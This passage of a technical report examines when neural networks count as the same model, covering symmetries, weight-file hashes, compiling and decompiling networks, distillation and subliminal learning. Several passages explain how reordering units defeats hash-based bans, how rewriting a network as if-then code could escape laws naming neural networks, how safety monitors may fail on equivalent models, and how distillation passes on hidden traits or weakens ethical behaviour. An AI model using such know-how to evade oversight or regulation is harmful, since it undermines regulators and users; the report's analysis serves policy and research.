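Two networks can compute the same function even when swapping units and rescaling weights cannot turn one into the other. For example, the inputs to the three units in ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(−y) add up to zero, so reversing the sign of all three leaves the output unchanged for every x and y. The result is ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y). Researchers call such an extra equivalence a hidden symmetry.

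On the lender's 16 pairs, ReLU(−x) is always zero, so the lender can drop it and keep ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y). This two-unit network gives every applicant the right answer, but it isn't a swapped or rescaled version of the original. The two networks can give different answers outside the lender's range. For x = −2 and y = 5, the original returns 7 and the new one returns 5. Identifiability theorems usually assume that the two networks agree on every real input, and Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that requiring agreement on fewer inputs can only leave more freedom in the weights.

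The three-unit example depends on an exact cancellation, which randomly chosen weights would almost never produce. Deeper networks can lose information more robustly, because a later layer may switch off over a whole region and hide the creases that earlier units make there.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved the broadest result so far. They call a setting of the weights identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function in the same architecture can be obtained from it by swapping and rescaling units. They showed that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable settings, meaning that all settings close enough to one in the set are also in the set.

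"Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and their theorem doesn't establish what share of an architecture's settings is identifiable. They also constructed an open set of settings that are not identifiable, even though no unit is superfluous. A developer therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether a particular trained network's settings are identifiable. Zhao and colleagues report experiments in which hidden symmetries became less likely as networks got wider and more likely as they got deeper.

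All these theorems compare networks of the same kind. They don't rule out the lender's if-then rule or its table as implementations of the same function, so they are little help to a legislator who wants to define AI by its form. The function narrows down the weights only after someone has specified that the implementation is, say, a ReLU network with two hidden units.

### Transformers

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their distinctive component is the attention head, which determines how much each token draws on each of the others. To compute a score for two tokens, a head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then takes the inner product of the results. The score depends only on the product of the two matrices. If the matrices were single numbers, a query weight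 of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same score as 1 and 6. With matrices, a developer can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. The same method works for the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on. The developer can also reorder the heads without changing the output.

These changes account for every equivalent setting of a basic attention layer if its matrices have full rank (no redundant columns) and no two heads have the same query-key product. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that almost all settings meet these conditions. They also prove that rotary position encoding, which many current models use to track word order, removes much of the freedom. It inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on how far apart the tokens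 are, and only matrices that commute with all these rotations still cancel. In a head of size 64, the query-key pair then has 64 freely adjustable numbers instead of 4,096, while the value-output pair keeps its 4,096.

The number of free matrices depends on the design. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that each group then has one free invertible matrix for queries and keys and another for values and outputs. Their result holds under similar conditions, but only for weights close to the original ones.

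Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. A standard model of that size has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head has size 64 and two free 64 × 64 matrices, which gives 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 dimensions. They also applied these symmetries to trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The outputs stayed the same to machine precision, while changes that violated the symmetries caused large errors.

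The group they call maximal includes only changes to attention heads, despite the title. A transformer also has ordinary layers of hidden units, which a developer can reorder like the lender's. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) includes those reorderings, mentions further rescalings and sign flips, and leaves the full set for a whole transformer block as an open problem. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) adds a rotation of the vectors that pass between layers, which the surrounding matrices can absorb, but its author isn't certain that the list is complete. So the known changes are a lower bound on the ways to change a whole model's weights without changing its function, even where the result for attention alone is exact.

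### What equivalent networks share inside

Researchers often study a network by recording its hidden activity, the numbers its hidden units produce for each input. Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different hidden activity. In the lender's network, the hidden units produce (3, 0) for the input pair (3, 0) and (0, 3) for the pair (0, 3). These two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0; it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. Adding a hidden unit that computes ReLU(10x + 10y), with an outgoing weight of zero, changes the vectors to (3, 0, 30) and (0, 3, 30). Their similarity rises to 0.99, while the network's outputs stay the same.

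Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied this effect in networks with one hidden layer. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activity is for every pair of inputs. These similarities could be nearly uncorrelated between networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that compute different functions. The known symmetries change hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, and spare units make more of these changes possible. The researchers also found conditions that remove the ambiguity. For instance, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights can make the similarities unique, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function.

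Equivalent networks have more in common at the last hidden layer. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two language models give identical scores to every possible next token, an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) turns one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. The proof requires that the hidden vectors span all available directions and that the final matrix, which turns them into scores, has full rank.

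The added unit in the lender's network violates the second condition, because its outgoing weight is zero and so the score never depends on it. Language models are more likely to satisfy the condition, since they compute tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand hidden numbers. Even when they do, an affine map can stretch distances and change angles, so Lee and Kondor's theorem is compatible with the mismatched similarities that Theiss and colleagues found.

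The result matters for probes, which are small classifiers that read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's hidden activity. If a linear probe works on the last layer of one model, an equivalent model has a linear probe that gives every input the same score. The probe's weights must change with the hidden vectors, so a safety monitor copied unchanged could fail on a model that behaves identically. Lee and Kondor also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, which are not equivalent, without any labelled examples for Mistral-7B. This is encouraging, but the exact guarantee covers only equal scores and only the last layer.

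### What a hash of a weight file identifies

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one weight produces an unrelated one. If two weight files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but the networks may still compute the same function. For example, swapping the lender's two units changes the hash but not the function.

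Hashes therefore suit a list of approved files much better than a list of banned ones. An auditor can check that a company is running the exact file that a regulator tested. But reordering a model's units changes the hash without any training and without reducing its quality, so it defeats a ban by hash as easily as padding does for ordinary programs. Listing the hashes of every equivalent file wouldn't help, since a single layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, while SHA-256 has only about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Export controls on weights would have the same problem if they named models by hash, because an exporter could reorder one layer first.

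Even a matching hash doesn't identify the function unless the software that reads the file is also specified. With the lender's six numbers, the program computes one function if it applies ReLU and another if it applies tanh.

A regulator could undo the known changes before computing the hash. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, software could rescale each unit so that the absolute values of its incoming weights add up to 1, and then sort the units. All three versions in the table would become the same file, with units (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) and outgoing weights of 2 and 1. However, rescaling by a factor such as 3 can leave rounding errors, and one wrong digit changes the hash. The procedure would also fail to remove differences due to idle units and hidden symmetries.

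Comparing numerical measurements with some tolerance avoids the rounding problem. Wang and Wang (2026), who ran the GPT-2 experiments, propose in *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* to identify equivalent models by computing quantities from a transformer's weights that stay the same under its known symmetries. This is useful because testing directly whether two large networks agree on every input can take far too long. But the method is meant to find exact equivalents, and a copier may not need one. The lender's network with the 0.99 weight, for example, would work just as well once its outputs are rounded.

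## Turning programs into networks and networks into programs

A network with reordered or rescaled units is still a network, so a law that names neural networks still covers it. To take it outside the law, a developer has to turn it into another kind of program. Conversely, turning ordinary software into a network can bring it under the law. Exact methods exist for both conversions, and some are easy to apply, but they rarely produce a program that a person can understand.

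### What universal approximation promises

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs, each between 0 and 1, some network with a single hidden layer stays within any chosen margin of error above zero on every input. The hidden units apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. People often cite this result, the universal approximation theorem, as proof of a broader claim, that neural networks can compute anything. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem in the same year that also covers functions with jumps, for which the network may be badly wrong on a small share of inputs.

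The theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Cybenko's proof doesn't show how to build the network, because it only derives a contradiction from the assumption that no such network exists. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training would find the right weights. It doesn't cover programs that read text of any length, because it requires a fixed number of inputs.

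Jumps matter in practice because many legal and commercial decisions have a cut-off. Suppose the lender's scores could be fractions, and it approved anyone whose larger score was at least 2.5. A continuous network can't jump from "no" to "yes", so its output has to pass through the values in between. Cybenko showed that if the lender rounds the output to the nearer answer, a suitable network errs only on applicants in a band just below the cut-off, and the band can be as narrow as the lender likes.

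This problem disappears when the scores are whole numbers. If m is the larger score, ReLU(m − 2) is 0 when m is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when m is 3, so the network gives exactly the right decision. More generally, any program with finitely many possible inputs has an exactly equivalent network, because the weights can store a table of the answer to every input, though for most programs this table would be impractically large.

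### Networks that can run any program

A network that runs once does a fixed amount of work, while a program can loop any number of times. A Turing-complete network therefore has to run repeatedly and be able to store an unlimited amount of data. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, met both requirements with a recurrent network, which feeds its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next step. They stored the data in the digits of a single number.

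Their method writes a list of bits as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The list "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first bit, the network computes 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25, which a clipped ReLU reduces to 1. To delete that bit, it computes 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, which is the code for the remaining 0. Reading again gives 4 × 1/4 − 2 = −1, which the clipped ReLU turns into 0. To add a bit to the front of a list, the network divides the fraction by 4, then adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Two such lists can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the position the machine is reading.

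With this method, 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, which can run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag later reduced the number to 886.

Numerical precision limits how much the network can store. Each stored bit takes up two binary digits of one unit's output, so an ordinary 64-bit number can hold only about 26 stored bits. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that if units can output only 0 or 1, the network is no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Strictly speaking, every physical computer is a finite automaton too, but a laptop has billions of bits of memory to use before that matters.

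Later constructions use much narrower networks. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) convert any Turing machine into a ReLU network with at most four units per layer that reproduces the machine exactly when run repeatedly. The number of repetitions is proportional to the machine's running time. The network can have many layers, though, and more complicated machines need more of them. Four numbers pass from one repetition to the next. One holds the tape to the left of the reading position, another holds the machine's state and the rest of the tape, a third is scratch space, and the last rises permanently above zero if the simulation ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. A 2025 construction without this input check needs only three units per layer.

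The arithmetic has to be exact because each move along the tape multiplies one of the numbers by 4, along with any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of an ordinary rounding error, would exceed 1 after 27 moves. Bournez and colleagues construct their weights rather than training them, and they leave open how their results carry over to trained networks.

A universal network could run the lender's if-then rule, with the rule encoded in its starting numbers. The software would then literally contain a neural network, and a law that defines AI by that form would cover it, even though the decisions still came from a one-line rule. This is the reverse of the Python interpreter trick. No sensible lender would do this, but it shows that "contains a neural network" can be true of any software.

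Transformers need repetition as well. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so the proofs let the model write intermediate tokens and read them back, a procedure called chain of thought. Early proofs assumed "hard" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. Softmax attention is good at counting, so the proof simulates a counter machine, whose only memory is a few counters, instead of a Turing machine. For arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about how far apart tokens are. Without it, the method can't even recognise palindromes.

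Computing with counters is very slow. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid the slowdown by fixing a time limit in advance and letting the model grow with the logarithm of that limit. For their model, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also wrote software that compiles Turing machines into working transformers, and checked it on random machines.

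| Construction | Network size for a given program | Precision | Network steps for t program steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag, recurrent network | Fixed | Grows with the data stored | Proportional to t |
| Bournez and colleagues, repeated ReLU network | Fixed, four units wide | Grows with the data stored | Proportional to t |
| Jiang and colleagues, softmax transformer | Fixed | Grows in proportion to t | Exponential in t |
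| Brösamle and Eckstein, softmax transformer | Grows with the logarithm of the time limit | Almost constant | Proportional to t |

This does not show that training would find these weights. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly summarised their work and continued from the summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain length. Making the long-chain models larger helped, as the theory had suggested, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. The theory is still too optimistic about some other tasks. For example, transformers can imitate finite automata in principle but are hard to train to do so.

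### Compiling a program into transformer weights

A developer who already has a program can turn it into a network without training the network. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's layers of hidden units do. "Select" determines which positions each position draws on, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a single pass through a transformer can't have them.

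Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Suppose each letter describes one month of a borrower's repayments, and "x" means a missed payment. The program then gives the share of payments missed to date:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
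|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Months selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Average over those months | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first draws the program as a graph, with one node per operation. It then lists every value each node could produce, which is possible because the alphabet and maximum length are fixed in advance. Next it translates the nodes one at a time. The test for "x" becomes a few hidden units that act as a small lookup table. The averaging step becomes an attention head whose query and key matrices give equal scores to all the selected months. In month 3, each of the three months therefore gets a weight of 1/3, and the head outputs (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

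In the remaining steps, which are routine, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers, gives every variable its own place in the vector that passes between layers, and writes out the matrices. The finished model uses 14 numbers per token: 12 for the input, one for the "x" test and one for the answer. Attention layers and hidden-unit layers must alternate, starting with attention, so the model has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.

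This is a real transformer, but nobody trained it. A law that defines AI as a neural network would cover it, but Utah's definition would not, because it requires a system that "is trained on data".

Compiled models are limited and probably easy to recognise. Tracr only approximates functions of numerical values, using straight-line pieces, and its models lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers have. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models often have more layers than they need, and much longer vectors than trained transformers. The larger obstacle is that somebody has to write the program first. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one by hand in any other language.

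### From weights to exact rules

Converting a network to ordinary code can be trivial. The lender's network is one line of Python: `return max(0, x) + max(0, y - x)`. Any other network can be written the same way, with its weights as constants. The code needs no machine-learning library or separate weight file, and it doesn't have to contain the word "neural". A model with seven billion weights becomes a program with seven billion constants, and reading it is no more informative than reading the weight file.

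A ReLU network can also be converted into a decision tree, which looks much more like a set of rules, as Aytekin (2022) describes in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. Each ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, only multiplication and addition are left, so the output is a linear formula. The tree checks one unit at a time and ends in the formula for that combination of on and off units.

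In the lender's network, one unit is on when x > 0 and the other when y > x. The tree has four endings:

| Is x > 0? | Is y > x? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x + (y − x) = y |
| Yes | No | x |
| No | Yes | y − x |
| No | No | 0 |

Scores are never negative, so a "no" to the question about x means x = 0. The last two outputs are then equal to y and x, the same as the two above them, so the question about x is unnecessary. Removing it leaves "output y if y > x, and x otherwise", the if-then rule the lender could have written at the start.

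*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without feedback loops) has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. Aytekin extends the idea to networks with any activation function, but acknowledges that a smooth function such as tanh would require infinitely many branches, which might not be useful.

Aytekin presents the trees as a way to explain how neural networks work, and for a tiny network that is fair. For a network with 13 parameters, trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5, the tree has 16 endings, but 11 can be removed because the questions leading to them are redundant or contradictory. The remaining five show that above x = 1 the network computes a straight line, 3.47x − 2.83, which is hard to see from the weights. The line is close at x = 2, where it gives 4.11 instead of 4, but at x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. The tree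 also uses an average of 2 multiplications and additions, compared with 16 for the network.

Size ruins this for larger networks. With 64 units in the first layer, as Aytekin notes, the tree has at least 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning. Pruning helps, because many combinations of "on" and "off" are impossible, and for one hidden layer there is a formula for how many can remain. If the network has n units and d inputs, each unit divides the space of inputs along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries create at most

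1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. The lender's network has two units and two inputs, so the limit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the table.

For 100 units and 10 inputs, the limit is about 2 × 10¹³ regions. That is far too many to read, though it is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable combinations. The network has 1,201 parameters and fits in five kilobytes, while a list of every region's formula, with 11 numbers in each, would take about 850 terabytes. A network with random weights reaches the limit if all real inputs count, although many of the regions may lie outside the range that a lender would use. The questions are also harder to read than "is y > x?", since each compares a weighted sum of all ten inputs with a threshold.

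Aytekin also gives a short algorithm that works out the relevant branch as it runs, so a developer who only wants the form of a rule-based program can avoid the storage problem. The algorithm runs an if-else test for each unit, records the results, and uses them to compute the next layer's formula. This program stores only the original weights and consists only of if-else tests and arithmetic. If a law exempted any software made of if-then rules, regardless of who wrote the rules or whether anyone could follow them, a ReLU network of any size could qualify. Later sections discuss whether existing law contains such a broad exemption.

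The tree method doesn't work for transformers, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the formula isn't linear even when you know which units are on. Variants of RASP can replace the tree for some simplified transformers. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) describes exact conversion in both directions between transformers with hard attention and B-RASP, a version of RASP that uses only true and false values. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a similar result for C-RASP, a version based on counting. A C-RASP program of a given depth can define a set of strings exactly when a fixed-precision transformer of the same depth can recognise it.

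### Extracting programs that people can read

Other researchers have aimed for code that a person can follow, and they usually give up exactness to get it. In a 2018 paper, before designing RASP, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used an algorithm by Dana Angluin to extract finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. The algorithm runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that fits the outputs. The researchers then compared the automaton with a simplified map of the network's internal states. Where the two disagreed, the researchers corrected one or the other and tried again. The extraction revealed that some networks with perfect test scores misclassified short, simple strings.

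In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues presented a method for turning neural networks into Python code. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, converted each network into a machine with discrete states, and searched for a short formula for each step. The method produced a correct program for 32 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when given the tasks directly, but it failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

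Work on transformers began with the easiest case. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from weights compiled by Tracr. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original programs. Compiled weights are easier to decompile than trained ones because Tracr keeps every variable in its own place, and nothing in ordinary training enforces that separation.

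*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained in the ordinary way. The models were small, with up to four layers and vectors of up to 256 numbers, and each was trained on a single task. The method first translates the model into a variant of RASP. This translation is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear operation, but the number of lines in the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers then delete everything that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations such as "is equal to".

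The task of finding the most frequent character in a string shows how much this second step matters. Huang and colleagues translated a one-layer model into 56 lines and a four-layer model into 16,201,616 lines. Both translations were reduced to equivalent three-line programs, which count each character's occurrences and choose the most frequent. The 16-million-line program was already exact, but a person can learn what the model does only from the three-line version.

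A short program counted as a success if it gave the same answer as the model on at least 90% of random test inputs, so it could be wrong on one input in ten. These were the results, grouped by whether a model trained on short inputs (under 50 tokens) also worked on longer ones (up to 150):

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
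|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues argue that the models that failed on longer inputs had never learned a simple algorithm, so there was no short program to find. This is plausible and fits earlier theory, but a failed search can't prove it. They accept that their method could miss a short program that does exist. The method also failed on five models that did work on longer inputs, which is a reason for caution.

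The successes also vary in how readable they are. One model judged which symbols could come next in a string of brackets nested up to four deep. Its program is easy to describe. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if any are open, and the end of the string if none are. The program for sorting numbers is just as short, but most of its logic is in a large matrix that no named operation could replace, so the researchers had to plot the matrix and interpret the pattern to explain it.

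*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for building C-RASP programs from examples of strings to accept and reject, without using a transformer's weights. The resulting program can serve as a readable stand-in for a transformer, but, as with distillation, it copies behaviour on examples and may work differently inside.

None of these methods comes close to working on a large language model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data covers so much, from grammar to facts about the world. They are more hopeful about individual skills. One of their extracted programs copies a string by finding the last place where the current token appeared and repeating whatever came after it. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language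 models that do the same. A company could perhaps show a regulator a readable program for a few such skills. It could already provide exact code for the whole model, but nobody would be able to follow it.

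## Copying a model from its outputs

Compiling, unwrapping or decompiling a network requires access to its weights. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, but customers can sometimes copy the model from its outputs alone. If the lender's network belonged to someone else, the lender could submit all 16 pairs of scores, record the outputs and have an exact copy as a table. With twenty scores, that would take 1.1 trillion queries. The practical alternative is distillation, which means querying the model on a sample of inputs and training a second model to give the same outputs. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

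### Queries, answers and a loss

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The developer first collects queries, which don't need correct answers attached. The teacher's training data works well for this.

Next, the developer runs the teacher on each query and records its outputs, preferably as a probability for every possible answer. Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "approve", "refer" and "decline", and gives one application raw scores of 4, 2 and 0. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Dividing the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even when τ is above 1:

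| | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Teacher, τ = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Untrained student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The bare decision, "approve", would hide the fact that "refer" came second.

The developer then needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. In the notation of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, it is

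L = α · H(y, σ(z_s)) + (1 − α) · τ² · H(σ(z_t/τ), σ(z_s/τ)).

Here z_t and z_s are the teacher's and student's raw scores, σ is softmax, and y is the correct answer, if known. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_j log q_j, which is lowest when q equals p. The number α sets the weight of the correct answer, so with α = 0 the student learns only from the teacher. The factor τ² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

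For the application in the table, with α = 0 and τ = 1, the untrained student has a loss of 1.10. The lowest possible loss is 0.44, which the student reaches only by matching all three of the teacher's probabilities. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over all the queries.

A language model has too many possible replies for anyone to list their probabilities. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes the usual substitute. The developer takes the reply y_T that the teacher wrote to a prompt x and trains the student to minimise −log P_S(y_T | x), which makes the student more likely to write the same reply. This needs only text from the teacher, so any paying customer can do it.

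The loss depends only on outputs, so the student can have a different size and design from the teacher. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models with 14 billion parameters into models with 0.5 billion. In 2006, Bucilă and colleagues compressed collections of thousands of simple models into a single shallow network. The student can also be a different kind of model from a neural network. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) uses a complex teacher's outputs to improve models that people can read. A bank could use this method to avoid a law that covers neural networks by name, although a rule based on a model's origin might still apply to the student.

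Teacher outputs also reduce the amount of data a developer needs. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on a tenth of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Students that learned from the correct labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and those that learned from a teacher reached 60.8%. Distillation doesn't always save computation, however, which matters for laws with compute thresholds. In two of three language-model pairings, it needed more computation than ordinary training once the teacher's work was counted.

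### How close the copies come

Stanton and colleagues distinguished accuracy, which is how often the student is right, from fidelity, which is how often it agrees with its teacher. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, their teacher was right 74.8% of the time and the student 75.3%, but the two models chose the same label for only 85.5% of the images. Given those error rates, they could have disagreed on almost half the images, so the student had clearly become similar to the teacher. It was still a poor copy by the standards of a software port, because it gave a different answer on about one image in seven.

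The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy was possible. Stanton and colleagues traced the mismatch mainly to training. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of the images used for distillation, and training more than sixteen times longer raised this only to 83%. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but with 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Someone who has only the teacher's outputs can't start from its weights. On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, outputs alone were enough for over 99% agreement.

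Those figures are from 2021 and mostly concern image classifiers. Ramesh and colleagues tested language models on 19 tasks. After distillation, small student models gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1% of one set of school arithmetic problems and 94.5% of another. Their accuracy also improved, but the students that agreed most with their teachers were not reliably the most accurate, and on the second set they tended to be less accurate. The students' written reasoning often differed from the teacher's, although the researchers measured this by overlap in wording, which would count a good paraphrase as a difference.

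The largest recent study gives more reason to doubt that distillation copies the teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an empty teacher that gave every answer equal probability. The empty teacher often produced the biggest gains in accuracy, so a student can improve without learning anything from its teacher. Real teachers did make students more similar to them in some settings, but the effect was often small. Where it was large, agreement rose more on inputs that the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. Some of this difference probably arises because any good model already agrees with the teacher on most of the inputs the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for an increase.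 But when Mason-Williams and colleagues planted a specific error in a teacher, distillation passed it on to the student.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports much stronger copying in software that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, and cut the gap by more than half on average. Students inherited mistakes here too. When two teachers disagreed about an event that should have been rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The amount of copying evidently varies a lot with the task, so a regulator would have to measure agreement for each student rather than assume a standard rate.

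A copy that closely agrees with the original model on ordinary tasks may not match it on safety. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that distillation can weaken truthfulness and ethical behaviour, because the queries used to train the copy may include few examples of either. They adjusted several distilled models to correct this. In models distilled from GPT-2, an old language model, the adjustment improved an ethics measure by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 1.6%. A tester who measured only perplexity would hardly notice the repair.

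### Equal accuracy without copying

Models trained independently can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* measures this by "ambiguity", the number of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.

Yes-or-no decisions can hide differences in how models estimate risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make all the same yes-or-no predictions, though one puts the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants could swap these models without anyone noticing, but one that sets interest rates by risk would charge that applicant a very different rate depending on which model it used.

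Distillation is meant to avoid this by training the student to agree with the teacher, but students of the same teacher can still differ. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled 1,000 students at each of several noise levels from a teacher that predicted house prices. The noisier the teacher's answers, the more the students differed. Developers distilling a language model usually record one reply per prompt, so chance affects what each student learns. Cui and Pei recommend averaging several replies, which reduces the noise in proportion to their number. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* proposes a related remedy for medicine, combining several models and letting the system decline to make some predictions.

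It is hard to tell a copy from an independent model by counting how often they agree. Stanton and colleagues compared their student models with students of a different teacher. The unrelated students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because all the models were right about the same easy cases. Shared mistakes, especially unusual ones, are probably better evidence of copying, because independent models can be wrong in many different ways.

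### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up habits that don't appear in its training data in any form a reader would recognise. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also found it in Qwen, an open-weight model, for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

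The first theory of the effect required the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A tiny network shows why this could matter. It has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight a and outgoing weights b and c. Its "number" output is a × b, its "cat" output is a × c, and all three weights start at 1. Someone increases the teacher's a to 1.2 to raise its cat output to 1.2, which also raises its number output to 1.2. A student with the original weights then trains only on the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally, to about 1.095 each, so its cat output also rises to about 1.095, though it never trained on that output.

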